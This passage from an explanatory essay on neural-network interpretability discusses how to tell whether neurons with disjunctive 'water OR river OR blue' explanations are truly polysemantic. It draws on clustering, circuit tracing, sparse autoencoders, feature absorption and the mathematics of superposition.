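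Gupta and Kumar conclude that the clusters correspond to features the neuron is tuned to detect. But as with the pasted cradle, the result is consistent with both readings. For a neuron with clusters of knives and forks, swapping in a spoon would be more informative than swapping in another knife.

### A shared property that the embedding misses

An embedding that represents meaning can separate inputs that activate a neuron for the same reason. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, studied this problem using words with several meanings. A neuron might be active in sentences about lenders and sentences about riversides because both contain the word "bank". A sentence encoder would probably put these in separate clusters, and a person who saw only the topics might call the neuron polysemantic.

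Ait Hou and Hwa measured how similar MLP neuron activations were within pairs of sentences that had the same word or different words, with the same meaning or different meanings. In all nine language models they tested, activations were more similar when the sentences shared a word with different meanings than when they had different words with the same meaning. The averages for the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, were 0.117 and 0.076, respectively.

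Ait Hou and Hwa also looked for neurons in GPT-2 that responded reliably to a particular word, without using information about its meaning. Of these neurons, 67 per cent responded about equally to two senses of the word, and only 0.1 per cent clearly preferred one. The category reading fits such neurons well, since a single property, the word's spelling, explains their activity. However, a correction for this effect reclassified only 6.5 to 10.4 per cent of the neurons that a standard score had flagged as polysemantic. They consider this a conservative estimate, but it leaves most of the flagged neurons unexplained.

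The same problem arises with images. An embedding that mainly reflects the kind of object will put cradles, buses and fire escapes in three clusters, even if the neuron responds to all three because of their vertical rails. In Inception V3, elliptical shapes formed a single cluster, which suggests that clustering the network's own activations may be less prone to this error, at least for simple shapes.

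Clusters are more useful for testing a proposed category than for deciding whether one exists. For example, a cluster of blue walls would count against "open water" as the category behind "water OR river OR blue". Finding no such cluster would be weaker evidence for "open water", because these methods use only the strongest activations and blue walls might activate the neuron only moderately.

### How much depends on the encoder

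Gupta and Kumar recomputed the distinctness of 200 neurons with a different text encoder, and the new ranking had a correlation of only 0.21 with the original. Neurons whose clusters had clear names under one encoder often lacked them under the other. They accept that distinctness depends on the encoder used to measure it.

The number of patches also affects the rankings. They call their rankings robust, but when neurons were ranked by the full index, the ranking from 40 patches per neuron had a correlation of only about 0.42 with the ranking from 50. With 10 patches, the correlation was about 0.21. Such a score may be adequate for choosing neurons to examine further, but it isn't reliable enough to judge a single neuron.

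Measures that don't use clusters still depend on an encoder. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) introduces the MonoSemanticity score, which is the average similarity between pairs of images, with more weight on images that activate the neuron strongly. It needs no threshold or number of clusters. But *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) reports that the score depends strongly on the image encoder and is higher if the encoder is anisotropic, meaning its vectors all point in similar directions.

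An encoder can give unrelated images a high cosine similarity if it adds the same component to every vector. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a similarity of 0. If the encoder adds a third entry of 2 to both, giving (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 2), the similarity rises to 0.8, although the images are no more alike. A neuron that responds to completely unrelated features could therefore score 0.8 with such an encoder, so researchers should compare a neuron's score with the score of randomly chosen images under the same encoder.

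### Different concepts at different strengths

One can also measure how strongly each kind of input activates the neuron. In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) recorded activations in several language models for texts with class labels, such as business, sport or technology news. A unit's activations for each class roughly followed a bell curve, and the average often differed between classes.

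They assigned each class the range of activations within 2.5 standard deviations of the unit's average for that class. They then set activations within the range to zero and compared this with silencing the same units entirely. In GPT-2, on a dataset of 14 topics, silencing whole units lowered accuracy on the target topic by 81 percentage points and on the others by 15. Silencing only the range lowered them by 78 and 1.5 points. In a Llama model, both methods lowered accuracy on the target topic by 99 points, but accuracy on the others fell by 91 points with whole units silenced and by 66 with only the ranges silenced.

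The ranges overlap more than the paper's summary suggests. For BERT, an older language model, the overlap was less than a quarter in 86 per cent of comparisons between two topics. For Llama with texts labelled by emotion, it was less than a quarter in only 4 per cent of comparisons and more than three quarters in 42 per cent. The units are coordinates of the vectors that pass between blocks, so they aren't neurons in the strict sense.

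Separate activation ranges are consistent with both readings. A polysemantic neuron could store one concept at low activations and another at high ones, but a neuron that responds to a single property that varies in degree would produce the same pattern. For example, a neuron that responds to how technical a text is could activate most on average for technology, less for business and least for sport.

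The masking results do not show which reading is right either. Silencing a range of the neuron's activations leaves more of them intact than silencing the whole neuron, so it should usually do less damage to other topics, whether the topics are unrelated features or different amounts of one property.

The texts at different points in the range offer a little more evidence. For one unit, texts about microprocessors produced average activations, and texts about wireless internet prices and mobile phone purchases produced the highest. That looks more like a gradual shift between related subjects than a jump between unrelated ones. However, Haider and colleagues selected the examples from texts of a single class, and a language model summarized them using only the dataset's labels, so a shared property without a label could have gone unnoticed.

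A better test would be to check the order of the ranges. If a neuron measures one property, inputs with an intermediate amount of it should produce intermediate activations, and a researcher should be able to predict which range new inputs will fall in. For example, a water detector's activation might rise steadily with the amount of water in view. La Rosa and colleagues found that windmills, closets and amusement parks occupy successive ranges of unit 368's activation, and it is hard to see what property could be increasing across them.

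### Relatedness as a matter of degree

Some of these results suggest that the choice between two readings is too crude. Coral and scuba divers are more closely related than apples and sports grounds, but less closely than two photographs of coral. There may be no fact about whether coral and scuba divers are one concept or two. O'Mahony and colleagues suggest that it may help to think of concepts as "varying continuously" in the activation space.

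On this view, a neuron has a position on a scale. One such scale is the distance at which the neuron's clusters merge, which is about 17 for the underwater neuron and about 28 for the neuron for apples and sports. Dreyer and colleagues (2025) propose another in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*. They always divide a neuron's examples into two clusters and measure how much the clusters' directions differ, which gives a degree of difference rather than a count of concepts. An alternative measure did worse in their user study.

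People can also give graded judgements. One of the PRISM paper's co-authors rated six neurons from 0 to 1, and the ratings correlated highly with the automatic scores. With only one rater and six neurons, this is just early evidence that the scale matches human judgement.

*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) avoids a fixed definition of polysemanticity because judgements of it depend on the inputs, the evaluation procedure and how finely one divides meanings. The paper compares the selectivity of groups of neurons as models grow, which requires only a relative measure. A relative measure is also enough for ranking neurons or checking whether a new training method makes them easier to interpret.

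Whether a neuron responds to one concept or two is sometimes a matter of degree, as with coral and divers. This explains why different teams count such different shares of neurons as polysemantic. But even though the border between one concept and two is vague, some cases are clear, such as a neuron that responds to both dice and poetry.

The existing scales also measure how similar the inputs are, not whether one property explains the neuron's response. Sentences about lenders and riversides have little in common, but the word "bank" can fully explain why a neuron is active on both. Conversely, a neuron could respond to two similar things for separate reasons. A similarity scale would be misleading in both cases.

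The neuron's response can also be a matter of degree, and measuring this doesn't require an encoder. Suppose a neuron is active on 8 per cent of the area of rivers and lakes, 3 per cent of the area of blue walls and 0.5 per cent of an average image. It is somewhere between a detector of open water and a neuron that responds to blue as readily as to water, and the figures describe it better than either label.

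A neuron can therefore vary both in how closely its inputs are related and in how strongly it responds to those outside the main category. One neuron might respond weakly to something unrelated to water, and another strongly to something similar to water, such as wet roads. A single polysemanticity score could give both neurons the same rating, although "open water" describes the first much better than the second.

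## Tracing what feeds the neuron and how later layers use it

The network's weights are more direct evidence of whether two inputs activate a neuron for the same reason than how similar the inputs look. A neuron's activation comes from units in earlier layers, and the neuron can influence the output only through its connections to later layers. A researcher can examine both kinds of connection without first deciding whether a blue wall resembles a river.

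For a neuron explained as "water OR river OR blue", tracing means finding out whether the three concepts activate it through the same upstream units, and whether the computation in later layers depends on which concept is present.

### When one clue is enough

A typical neuron adds up its weighted inputs and a constant called the bias, and outputs zero if the total is negative. Suppose three units in the layer below detect ripples, reflections and blue. Each is 1 if it finds its pattern and 0 otherwise, and the neuron gives each a weight of 1. With these invented numbers, the neuron's response to blue depends on the bias:

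| Image | Sum of inputs | Activation with a bias of −1.5 | Activation with a bias of −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue wall | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Grey river with ripples and reflections | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Blue lake with ripples and reflections | 3 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

With a bias of −1.5, blue strengthens the neuron's response to things that already look like water but doesn't activate it on its own, as the category reading predicts. With a bias of −0.5, blue alone activates the neuron, as the polysemantic reading predicts. The weights are the same in both cases, so a connection from a blue detector is not evidence for either reading until someone checks how the neuron responds to blue alone.

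In favourable cases, the weights come close to a full explanation. Olah and colleagues studied curve-detecting neurons in an early layer of InceptionV1. Simpler curve detectors excite such a neuron when they detect part of a curve in a similar orientation, and inhibit it when the orientation is opposite. The researchers used this account to set the weights of a new detector by hand, and it behaved much like the original. They saw no sign of a second cause of firing, although they did not understand many of the smaller weights. The later neurons that rely on curve detectors detect circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature, all of which involve curves. If a supposed water detector passed the same checks, it would be hard to argue that it was polysemantic.

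Neurons in later layers are harder to trace because the units that feed them may be polysemantic too. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, the connection represents 25 possible relations between meanings, which nobody can consider individually.

### Grouping inputs by their pathways

Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, automated the search for separate pathways. They assume that each feature of a polysemantic neuron has its own circuit, a set of connected units, and that these circuits meet at the neuron. For an image that activates neuron k, their method gives each unit i in the layer below the score

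R_i = A_i · ∂A_k / ∂A_i,

where A_i and A_k are the activations of the unit and the neuron. The derivative measures how much A_k changes when A_i changes slightly. In the example above, the derivative is simply the weight whenever the neuron is active, so the scores for ripples, reflections and blue are (1, 1, 0) for the grey river and (1, 1, 1) for the lake. A blue wall scores (0, 0, 1) if the bias is −0.5. If the bias is −1.5, the wall does not activate the neuron and never enters the analysis. For such a simple neuron, these scores are the same products that make up Foote's neuron embeddings.

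Dreyer and colleagues took the 100 images that most activated each neuron, calculated the scores for the whole layer below, and grouped the images by those scores with k-means, usually into two clusters. Each cluster's centre defines what they call a virtual neuron. A new image belongs to the virtual neuron whose centre is nearest to the image's scores.

They applied this to the second-to-last layer of three networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. In ResNet-50, the method separated one neuron's images into printed letters and orcas, and another's into badgers and hot dogs with ketchup and mustard. The first neuron looks clearly polysemantic. The second is less clear, because badgers' faces and the hot dogs both have bold stripes, and the neuron may be responding to those. This is speculation, but two clusters of scores can't rule it out, since the network could detect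 stripes on fur and stripes of sauce with different units and still use them for the same purpose.

K-means returns two clusters even for a neuron that detects only one thing, so the researcher has to measure how far apart the clusters are. Dreyer and colleagues cropped each image to the part that mattered to the neuron and embedded the crops with CLIP. They compared the average distance between crops in different clusters with the average distance within a cluster. PURE separated the crops better than O'Mahony and colleagues' method, which clusters by the activations of the neuron's whole layer. It did almost as well as clustering the crops with DINOv2, another image encoder. The advantage over whole-layer activations held for two to five clusters and in all three networks.

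This is probably because whole-layer activations reflect everything in the image. One neuron responded to vegetation on the horizon, and the images that activated it had quite different whole-layer activations if they also contained boats or aeroplanes. PURE's scores depend much less on such objects because they contribute little to the neuron's activation.

However, this evaluation scores clusters by their agreement with CLIP, so it again measures visual similarity. The problem is clearest for neuron 271, which responds to toy windmills and dog ears. According to Dreyer and colleagues, it seems to detect triangular shapes. CLIP separates the dogs from the windmills, whereas PURE's scores for them are close together. This disagreement lowers PURE's score in the evaluation, although PURE's result is probably the better one. "Windmill OR dog" would be a disjunction of unrelated words that describes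 a single property, like the one for vertical rails. Dreyer and colleagues acknowledge the problem and ask whether the aim should be to separate inputs that look different or inputs that the model processes differently. Interpreting an OR-formula requires the second kind of separation.

PURE can group a neuron's top images by class instead of by what the neuron detects. This can happen when many of the images come from one class, such as lacewings, because their scores are so similar that k-means puts them together. PURE also traces back only one layer, so two sets of units that are distinct in that layer can still depend on the same detector in an earlier one. Dreyer and colleagues leave the clustering of full circuits to future work.

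### Left-facing and right-facing dogs

Two pathways can be separate over several layers and still serve a single category. Olah and colleagues found that InceptionV1 processes left-facing and right-facing dog heads in two mirror-image pathways. Over three layers, the pathways detect corresponding things, such as a head with a neck on the appropriate side, and inhibit each other. The network then combines them in neurons that respond to a dog's head facing either way. Olah and colleagues call this pattern "unioning over cases".

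If a dataset had separate labels for the two directions, the formula for such a neuron would be "left-facing dog head OR right-facing dog head". PURE might well find two clusters, but the neuron is faceted, like the cutlery neuron, and few people would call it polysemantic.

The separation is incomplete, because parts of the head also influence the final neurons by more direct routes that bypass the left and right pathways. Olah and colleagues had not yet tested their account by editing the weights, which would be the most direct check. If the account is right, removing the connections from one pathway should greatly weaken the response to dogs facing one way and leave the response to dogs facing the other way mostly intact.

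### Cars among the dog detectors

In another part of InceptionV1, separate pathways meet at a neuron for no such reason. A neuron in a middle layer detects cars by responding to windows above and wheels below. Olah and colleagues found that in the next layer, the network spreads the car feature over several neurons that seem to mainly detect other things, particularly dogs, instead of keeping a dedicated car detector.

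The formula for one of these neurons might be "dog OR car". A neuron in the previous layer had already isolated cars, and the network then mixed them with dogs, so the mixed neuron is unlikely to detect a property that dogs and cars share. Olah and colleagues, who use this as their example of superposition, think that the mixing saves neurons and that a later layer can still recover the dog feature as long as dogs and cars rarely appear together.

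Both kinds of neuron receive input from two pathways, so what the pathways contain is more informative than how many there are. The left and right pathways for dogs have corresponding parts, and mirroring a photograph should shift activity from one to the other while the final neuron stays active. Activity can't be shifted between dog and car pathways in the same way, because no comparable change to a photograph turns a dog into a car.

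The network's task provides another clue. A classifier trained on ImageNet has to give different answers for dogs and cars, but the direction a dog faces never changes the correct answer. A scene classifier may have no reason to distinguish river water from lake water at some stage, but it would often make mistakes if it confused water with blue walls. This clue is weaker for neurons in early layers, since one detector there can serve many purposes.

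### How later layers could tell water from blue

A neuron has one set of outgoing weights. If a river and a blue wall both raise its activation to 5, it contributes the same amount to the next layer in both cases. Showing that the neuron supports the same conclusion for every disjunct therefore doesn't establish that the disjuncts form one category, because the same would be true of a polysemantic neuron.

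A more useful test is to look for other neurons that correct for this one. Suppose the neuron adds to the score for "swimming hole". If it responds to blue walls, something else has to lower that score in a blue bedroom, perhaps a neuron that detects beds. A researcher could silence the correcting neurons and see whether the network starts to classify blue bedrooms as swimming holes. Rivers and lakes should need less correction, at least where the network treats them as the same. But a water detector that sometimes fires by mistake would also need correction, so this test can support the polysemantic reading only if the neuron regularly responds to blue walls.

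For a neuron in the last hidden layer, one can also check whether each disjunct is associated in the training data with the answer the neuron supports. Mu and Andreas found a "contradiction" neuron whose formula includes the verb "sleeping", one of the two words most strongly associated with that answer. If the other verbs in the formula have a similar association, the neuron needs no correction for any of them. If a disjunct were associated with a different answer, the neuron would push the network toward the wrong answer whenever that word appeared.

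### Bluer water and a pasted igloo

Mu and Andreas also edited images to see whether they could predict the network's mistakes from a neuron's formula. They chose neurons with large weights towards a particular scene. Many of these weights made obvious sense, such as those from neurons for water, foliage and rivers towards "swimming hole". When a formula contained something odd, they changed an image to match it and recorded the new predictions of the ResNet-18 they had probed and of three other networks trained on the same scenes.

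One neuron with a large weight towards "swimming hole" responds to water that is not blue. When Mu and Andreas made the water in a photograph of a swimming hole bluer, several of the networks changed their prediction to "grotto". They take this as a sign that different networks pick up the same bias from the training data. The result is evidence that the colour of water affects how these networks classify scenes, but it is weaker evidence about the neuron, because three of the networks do not contain it. The neuron's formula also uses AND NOT, so the experiment does not test whether the parts of a disjunction belong together.

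The igloo result is more relevant to disjunctions. A neuron that contributes to the "clean room" prediction also responds to ice and igloos. When Mu and Andreas pasted an igloo into a photograph of a corridor, ResNet-18's prediction changed from "corridor" to "clean room". The prediction changed for most sizes and positions of the igloo, but a very small igloo had no effect. The other networks did not all make the same mistake, and Mu and Andreas conclude that the error is an artefact of this model.

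A mistake that only one network makes fits the polysemantic reading quite well. If clean rooms and igloos share a neuron only because the network was short of neurons, another network would probably combine different things. But the neuron might instead detect bright white surfaces, which would include both. Other networks might use that category less, or spread it over neurons with different weights. To tell these explanations apart, one could paste in a white sheet and an igloo darkened to grey. A detector of white surfaces should respond to the sheet but hardly to the grey igloo.

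Changing an image affects many neurons at once, so neither experiment isolates this neuron. A researcher could paste in the igloo, reset only this neuron to its value for the original corridor, and run the rest of the network. If the prediction returned to "corridor", the neuron would be necessary for the mistake. Mu and Andreas warn against treating their explanations as causal proof that a model encodes a concept.

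### Splitting an activation into features

One can also try to work out which features make up a whole layer's activations, rather than follow single connections, and then see which features involve the neuron. This might be necessary because a single neuron can respond to unrelated inputs. Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* describes a neuron in a small language model that was active for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, which have no apparent common property. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained a sparse autoencoder on a one-layer transformer and obtained many features that were easier to interpret than the transformer's neurons.

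Each entry in the autoencoder's dictionary is a direction, a particular combination of neurons. If the autoencoder works on the neurons themselves, its reconstruction of neuron k for an input x is

x̂_k = b_k + D_k1 f_1(x) + D_k2 f_2(x) + …,

where f_j(x) is the strength of entry j for this input, D_kj is the neuron's share in that entry, and b_k is a constant. The formula divides the neuron's activation among the entries.

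Suppose the dictionary has an entry for open water, in which the neuron's share is 0.6, and an entry for blue, in which its share is 0.5. If each entry has a strength of 2 when active, a grey river gives the neuron 1.2 from open water, and a blue wall gives it 1.0 from blue. This would support the polysemantic reading. The category reading would be more plausible if the neuron's share in blue were zero and it still responded to pictures of the sea.

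This calculation requires an autoencoder trained on the layer that contains the neuron, but researchers often train autoencoders on the vectors that pass between a transformer's blocks. One should also check the difference between the real activation and x̂_k, because if the reconstruction misses the neuron's response to blue walls, the dictionary's features cannot explain that response.

Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, factorize the activations directly. They arrange them in a matrix A, with a row for each neuron and a column for each token, and look for two smaller matrices whose product approximates it:

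A ≈ ZY.

Each column of Z describes a feature as a group of neurons, and the method keeps only the column's largest values so that the group stays small. The nonnegative entries of Y measure how strongly each feature contributes to each token. A neuron's row in Z therefore shows which features include it, and Y shows which tokens those features contribute to.

When Shafran and colleagues amplified these features in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, the models' text moved towards the intended concept more reliably than with features from sparse autoencoders. A feature that changes the output in the expected way is more likely to be one the network uses.

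### One group of neurons for seven weekdays

A neuron can take part in several features without being polysemantic. Shafran and colleagues found a separate feature for each day of the week. All seven features shared a core group of neurons, and each also had neurons of its own. A core neuron might get the formula "Monday OR Tuesday OR Wednesday" and so on through the week, and it would count as part of at least seven features.

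To find out what the groups do, the researchers gave GPT-2 Large the words "I think that" and amplified one group at a time. They measured how much the score of each weekday changed as the next word:

| Amplified neurons | Change in the day's own score | Change in the other days' scores |
|---|---|---|
| Shared by all days | +4.7 to +6.0 for every day | |
| Only Tuesday's | +0.5 | −3.3 to −2.2 |
| Only Thursday's | +4.5 | −1.7 to +0.6 |
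| Only Saturday's | +2.4 | −0.7 to +0.7 |
| Only Sunday's | +2.6 | −2.0 to −0.4 |

The core group promoted all seven days by similar amounts, so it seems to represent weekdays in general. Each day's own neurons promoted that day and lowered the others in 40 of 42 cases. The network thus uses both the general category and the distinctions between its members. This is good evidence that the core group represents a category, but Shafran and colleagues amplified whole groups, and a single neuron might behave differently.

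They also applied the factorization repeatedly, each time with fewer features. On sentences about units of time, the features for single days combined into broader ones, such as the weekend, and then into "day of the week". One could do the same with the features behind an OR-formula's disjuncts. They probably belong together if they combine early into a feature that makes sense, but if they combine only when very few features are left, the method may have merged them just because it had too few to keep them separate.

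### Larger dictionaries split categories

The main objection is that the number of features depends on the size of the dictionary. Bricken and colleagues found a single feature for text in base64, a way of encoding data as ordinary characters. In a larger dictionary they found three, for letters, digits and encoded text. A neuron that detected base64 would have one feature in the smaller dictionary and three in the larger, even though the neuron was the same.

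Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, argue that no dictionary size gives the correct list of features. In their simplest example, with three colours and three shapes, six entries are enough to describe every coloured shape, but a blue square needs two active entries, "blue" and "square". A dictionary with nine entries can have one for each combination, so a blue square needs only one active entry. Because training rewards having few active entries, a larger dictionary may learn "blue square" even if the network represents colour and shape separately.

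To look for this in a real model, they took a dictionary of 49,152 entries for GPT-2 Small and trained a second sparse autoencoder on the entries themselves. This second autoencoder represented each entry as a combination of, on average, about four broader components. The entry for Albert Einstein, for example, split into components for science, famous people and Germany, among others. Given descriptions of an entry's components, another language model picked the right entry out of five 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. But the components accounted for only 55 per cent of the variation among the entries, so many entries probably contain something these components miss.

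Small dictionaries have the opposite fault and leave features out. When Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries of 768 and 1,536 entries, 657 entries in the larger one, including one for the phrase "make sure", had no close match in the smaller one. A neuron that responds to two features could therefore seem to detect only one because the dictionary was too small to include the other.

### Categories with holes in them

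Splitting can also distort the features that remain. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) examined a dictionary entry that seemed to detect words beginning with S. It activated on most such words but not on "short", which had its own entry. That entry had taken over the information that the word begins with S. When the researchers removed the S direction from the "short" entry, turning that entry off no longer had a significant effect on the model's ability to name the first letter.

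Chanin and colleagues call this absorption and reproduced it in a small experiment with four known features. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When one occurred only together with another, as "short" occurs only with "begins with S", the entry for the more general feature stopped responding whenever the specific one was present, so a single active entry could represent both features. They found absorption in every sparse autoencoder for language models that they tested, and changing the autoencoder's size or sparsity did not remove it.

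Absorption could make a water detector look polysemantic. Suppose the network represents swimming pools as the sum of two directions, one for open water and one for details such as tiles, and the neuron contributes only to the open-water direction, with a share of 0.6. After absorption, the dictionary has an entry for pools that combines both directions, and the entry for open water doesn't activate on pools. The neuron now has a share of 0.6 in both entries. A researcher would count two features, although the neuron responds to pools only because they contain water.

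The test Chanin and colleagues used can correct this. One can remove the open-water direction from the entry for pools and measure the neuron's share again. In this example, the share falls to zero. If it stayed high, the neuron would be responding to something else about pools.

### What survives the objection

Chanin and colleagues do not regard every split as a problem. They found separate entries for capital and lower-case L, and note that both are easy to recognize and that one entry or two may be more useful, depending on the purpose. A researcher can usually see that such entries belong together. The objection is therefore serious for anyone counting features, but less so for anyone identifying them.

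For example, a large dictionary might have no entries for "water" or "blue", only for "blue water", "grey water" and "blue wall". A neuron that detected open water would take part in the first two. A polysemantic neuron that responded separately to water and to blue would take part in all three. Both neurons would take part in several features, and only "blue wall" would distinguish them.

Shafran and colleagues argue instead that splitting may reflect how the network builds specific features out of groups of neurons, and need not be a by-product of training an autoencoder. In their weekday example, amplifying the neurons for one day had a different effect from amplifying the neurons shared across days, which supports their view. However, this shows only that the network distinguishes the days, which is no reason to call a weekday neuron polysemantic. Their evidence also comes from factorizations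 with fewer than 500 features, so it is unclear what would happen with dictionaries as large as those in which Leask and colleagues found combinations.

Comparing dictionaries of several sizes also helps. If "river" and "lake" have separate entries in a large dictionary but share one in a smaller dictionary, that is some evidence that they are related. If "blue wall" has no counterpart in the smaller dictionary, the researcher should check whether that dictionary failed to capture it. A missing entry can show up as a larger error. On text that activated the entry for "make sure", the error rose by 0.59 in the dictionary without this entry and by 0.29 in the one that had it.

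Leask and colleagues advise researchers to try several dictionary sizes and choose one that suits the task. For "water OR river OR blue", the dictionary must be detailed enough to separate blue walls from water, but it does not need to separate rivers from lakes.

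## What a disjunctive explanation shows about superposition

A layer can have many neurons with OR-formulas without being in superposition, that is, without representing more features than it has neurons. An OR-formula does not show that a neuron is polysemantic if the disjuncts belong to one category or if the search added one of them only because it raised the IoU. Even if every disjunct is a separate feature that the network uses, so that the neurons are polysemantic, the layer may still not be in superposition.

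The second step is hard because polysemanticity is a property of one neuron, while superposition is a property of the whole layer. Gurnee and colleagues point out that showing superposition conclusively requires finding more features than neurons. For the 512 neurons that Mu and Andreas probed, that is at least 513 features. No single formula can provide that count. Adding up the labels in all 512 formulas does not provide it either, because several labels can belong to one feature.

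### More features than dimensions

Suppose a layer has d neurons and represents n features. Each feature has a direction, a list of d numbers that gives its effect on each neuron. If these directions are the columns of a matrix W and the features have strengths x, the layer's activations are

h = Wx.

Elhage and colleagues say that such a layer exhibits superposition if the matrix WᵀW, which contains the dot products between all pairs of directions, is not invertible. If the matrix is invertible, the activations determine the strength of every feature. Otherwise, some different combinations of strengths produce the same activations. The matrix is never invertible when there are more features than neurons.

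A network can tolerate such confusions only if they are rare. Gurnee and colleagues distinguish two kinds of interference between features. In alternating interference, one feature is present and the network must not respond as if another were present. This is fairly easy, because the absent feature produces only a weak signal, which a threshold can remove. In simultaneous interference, both features are present, and the network must not treat their combined signal as, say, one feature at twice its strength.

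Sparsity matters because the two kinds of interference shrink at different rates as features become rarer. If each feature is present independently with probability p, the benefit of representing it and the alternating interference are both proportional to p, while simultaneous interference is proportional to p². Making the features ten times rarer cuts the benefit by a factor of ten but the simultaneous interference by a factor of a hundred. Consistent with this, small experimental networks tend to use superposition for features that rarely occur together rather than for those that often do.

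If the concepts in an OR-formula often occur together, that is some evidence against superposition. Water and blue often occur together in photographs, so a network would gain little by packing them into the same neuron to save space. If both activate the neuron, the network is more likely using blue as a clue to water. But if two concepts never occur together, that doesn't show superposition. Each photograph has a single scene label, so "bullring" and "pitch" never occur together, whether or not they belong to one category.

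### One formula, two kinds of layer

A formula gives little information about superposition, as two invented layers with two neurons each show. The first layer represents water along (1, 1) and blue along (1, −1). The second represents water along (0.5, 0.87), blue along (0.5, −0.87) and dogs along (−1, 0), with 120 degrees between each pair of directions. The table gives the activations of both neurons when each feature has a strength of 1.

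| What the image contains | Two features at right angles | Three features 120 degrees apart |
|---|---|---|
| Water | (1, 1) | (0.5, 0.87) |
| Blue | (1, −1) | (0.5, −0.87) |
| A dog | (0, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| Water and blue | (2, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Water, blue and a dog | (2, 0) | (0, 0) |

In the first layer, the dot product of the two directions is 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0, so they are at right angles. WᵀW has 2s on its diagonal and 0s elsewhere, so it is invertible. The strength of water is half the sum of the two activations, and the strength of blue is half their difference. There is no superposition here. The first neuron responds to both features because their directions aren't aligned with individual neurons.

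In the second layer, every pair of directions has a dot product of −0.5. WᵀW has 1 on its diagonal and −0.5 everywhere else. Each row adds up to zero, so the matrix is not invertible. As the last line of the table shows, equal amounts of water, blue and dog cancel out, and the layer responds as if the image contained none of them.

Later layers can still use this arrangement if the features are rare. A layer can measure each feature by taking the dot product of the activations with that feature's direction. When only water is present, the result is 1 for water and −0.5 for blue and dogs, and setting negative values to zero removes the error. When water and blue are both present, the result is only 0.5 for each. If each feature is present in 1 per cent of images, independently of the others, then about 1 per cent of the images with at least one feature have more than one. That share rises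 to 57 per cent if each feature is present in half of all images.

The first neuron is positive for water and for blue in both layers, so its formula could be "water OR blue" in both. The second neuron is positive only for water in both layers. Even a complete set of formulas would therefore not distinguish the layers. They differ because the dog lowers the first neuron's activation in the second layer, and formulas for high activations do not include this.

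The first layer is less realistic if the network sets negative activations to zero. Blue at a strength of 2 would then give (2, 0), the same as water and blue at a strength of 1 each, so mixing the features loses information even though there are enough neurons for both. For this reason, Gurnee and colleagues find it surprising that features share neurons in layers that apply a nonlinear function to each neuron separately. No such function acts on the vectors that pass between a transformer's blocks, so they would expect mixed coordinates there even without superposition. A polysemantic neuron in the strict sense is therefore somewhat better evidence of superposition than a polysemantic coordinate of those vectors.

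### Sharing neurons without a shortage

The layer that Mu and Andreas probed may not have a shortage of neurons. ResNet-18 averages each of the layer's 512 channels over the image, then computes a score for each of 365 kinds of scene as a weighted sum of those averages. The scores can therefore depend on at most 365 independent directions. The layer may well represent more than that, for instance objects that count as evidence for several scenes. But the final step doesn't require it to, so we can't assume that a lack of neurons explains the 31 per cent that Mu and Andreas judged polysemantic.

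Features can also come to share a neuron by accident. Lecomte and colleagues (2024) showed that polysemantic neurons can arise even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. The random initial weights may happen to favour the same neuron for two features, and training can then strengthen the overlap instead of removing it.

A rough calculation shows how common such accidents could be. Suppose each of 365 features is assigned at random to one of 512 neurons. On average, about 82 neurons, or 16 per cent, would have two or more features, while about 250 would have none. Real training is less random and may separate many of the features that share a neuron, but a layer could still have dozens of polysemantic neurons and many unused ones.

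Whether this case counts as superposition depends on the definition. It doesn't count if superposition requires more features than neurons, because there are fewer features than neurons here. But if two features use only the same neuron, their directions lie along the same line and WᵀW is not invertible, so the layer meets Elhage and colleagues' definition. The features share a neuron by chance, not because there are too few neurons.

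If features share neurons only because there are too few neurons, the sharing should stop once there are enough, but if they share by chance, it should decline gradually as neurons are added. In the random model, 365 features form about 130 pairs that share a neuron when there are 512 neurons, 65 with 1,024, and still six or seven with 10,240. A researcher could train networks of several widths and see which pattern the number of polysemantic neurons follows.

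Both definitions also assume that features are directions whose effects add up. Barez and colleagues cite substantial evidence that this is not true of every representation. A neuron might signal one thing at medium activation and another at high activation, as unit 368 may do for windmills, closets and amusement parks. A network might also memorize images in a dense code. Ten on-off neurons can give each of 1,024 images its own pattern, with each neuron on for half of the images. The formula for any one of these neurons would be a long list of unrelated things, even though the layer has no features in the usual sense and so cannot have more features than neurons.

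Labels can outnumber neurons because features combine. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons in a language model that respond to a person's gender and to whether the person is alive. They suggest that a model would naturally represent a living female soccer player by combining neurons for "living", "female" and "plays soccer". These three neurons can distinguish eight groups of people. If a dataset had a label for each group but none for "female", the formula for the "female" neuron would join four of the labels with OR. The neuron would have a disjunctive explanation without being polysemantic, and the layer would not be in superposition.

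### Three neurons for "social security"

More direct evidence of superposition comes from starting with a feature and looking for the neurons that represent it. Gurnee and colleagues did this in seven Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used sparse probes, simple classifiers that predict whether a feature is present from the activations of at most k neurons.

The main test of superposition used 21 two-word phrases, such as "social security" and "prime factors", that mean something different from their separate words. The models receive the two words as separate tokens, so they have to detect the phrase. The probes had to distinguish each phrase from word pairs that contained only one of its words.

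Many single neurons detected particular phrases almost perfectly, but on a wider range of text the same neurons also responded to many unrelated phrases. A researcher who had skipped the wider text would have called them detectors for the original phrases. One neuron in the smallest model responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven". In a run over 10 billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest activations were on German words beginning with "Schönhe", so a researcher who looked only at the top examples would have missed almost everything else it responded to.

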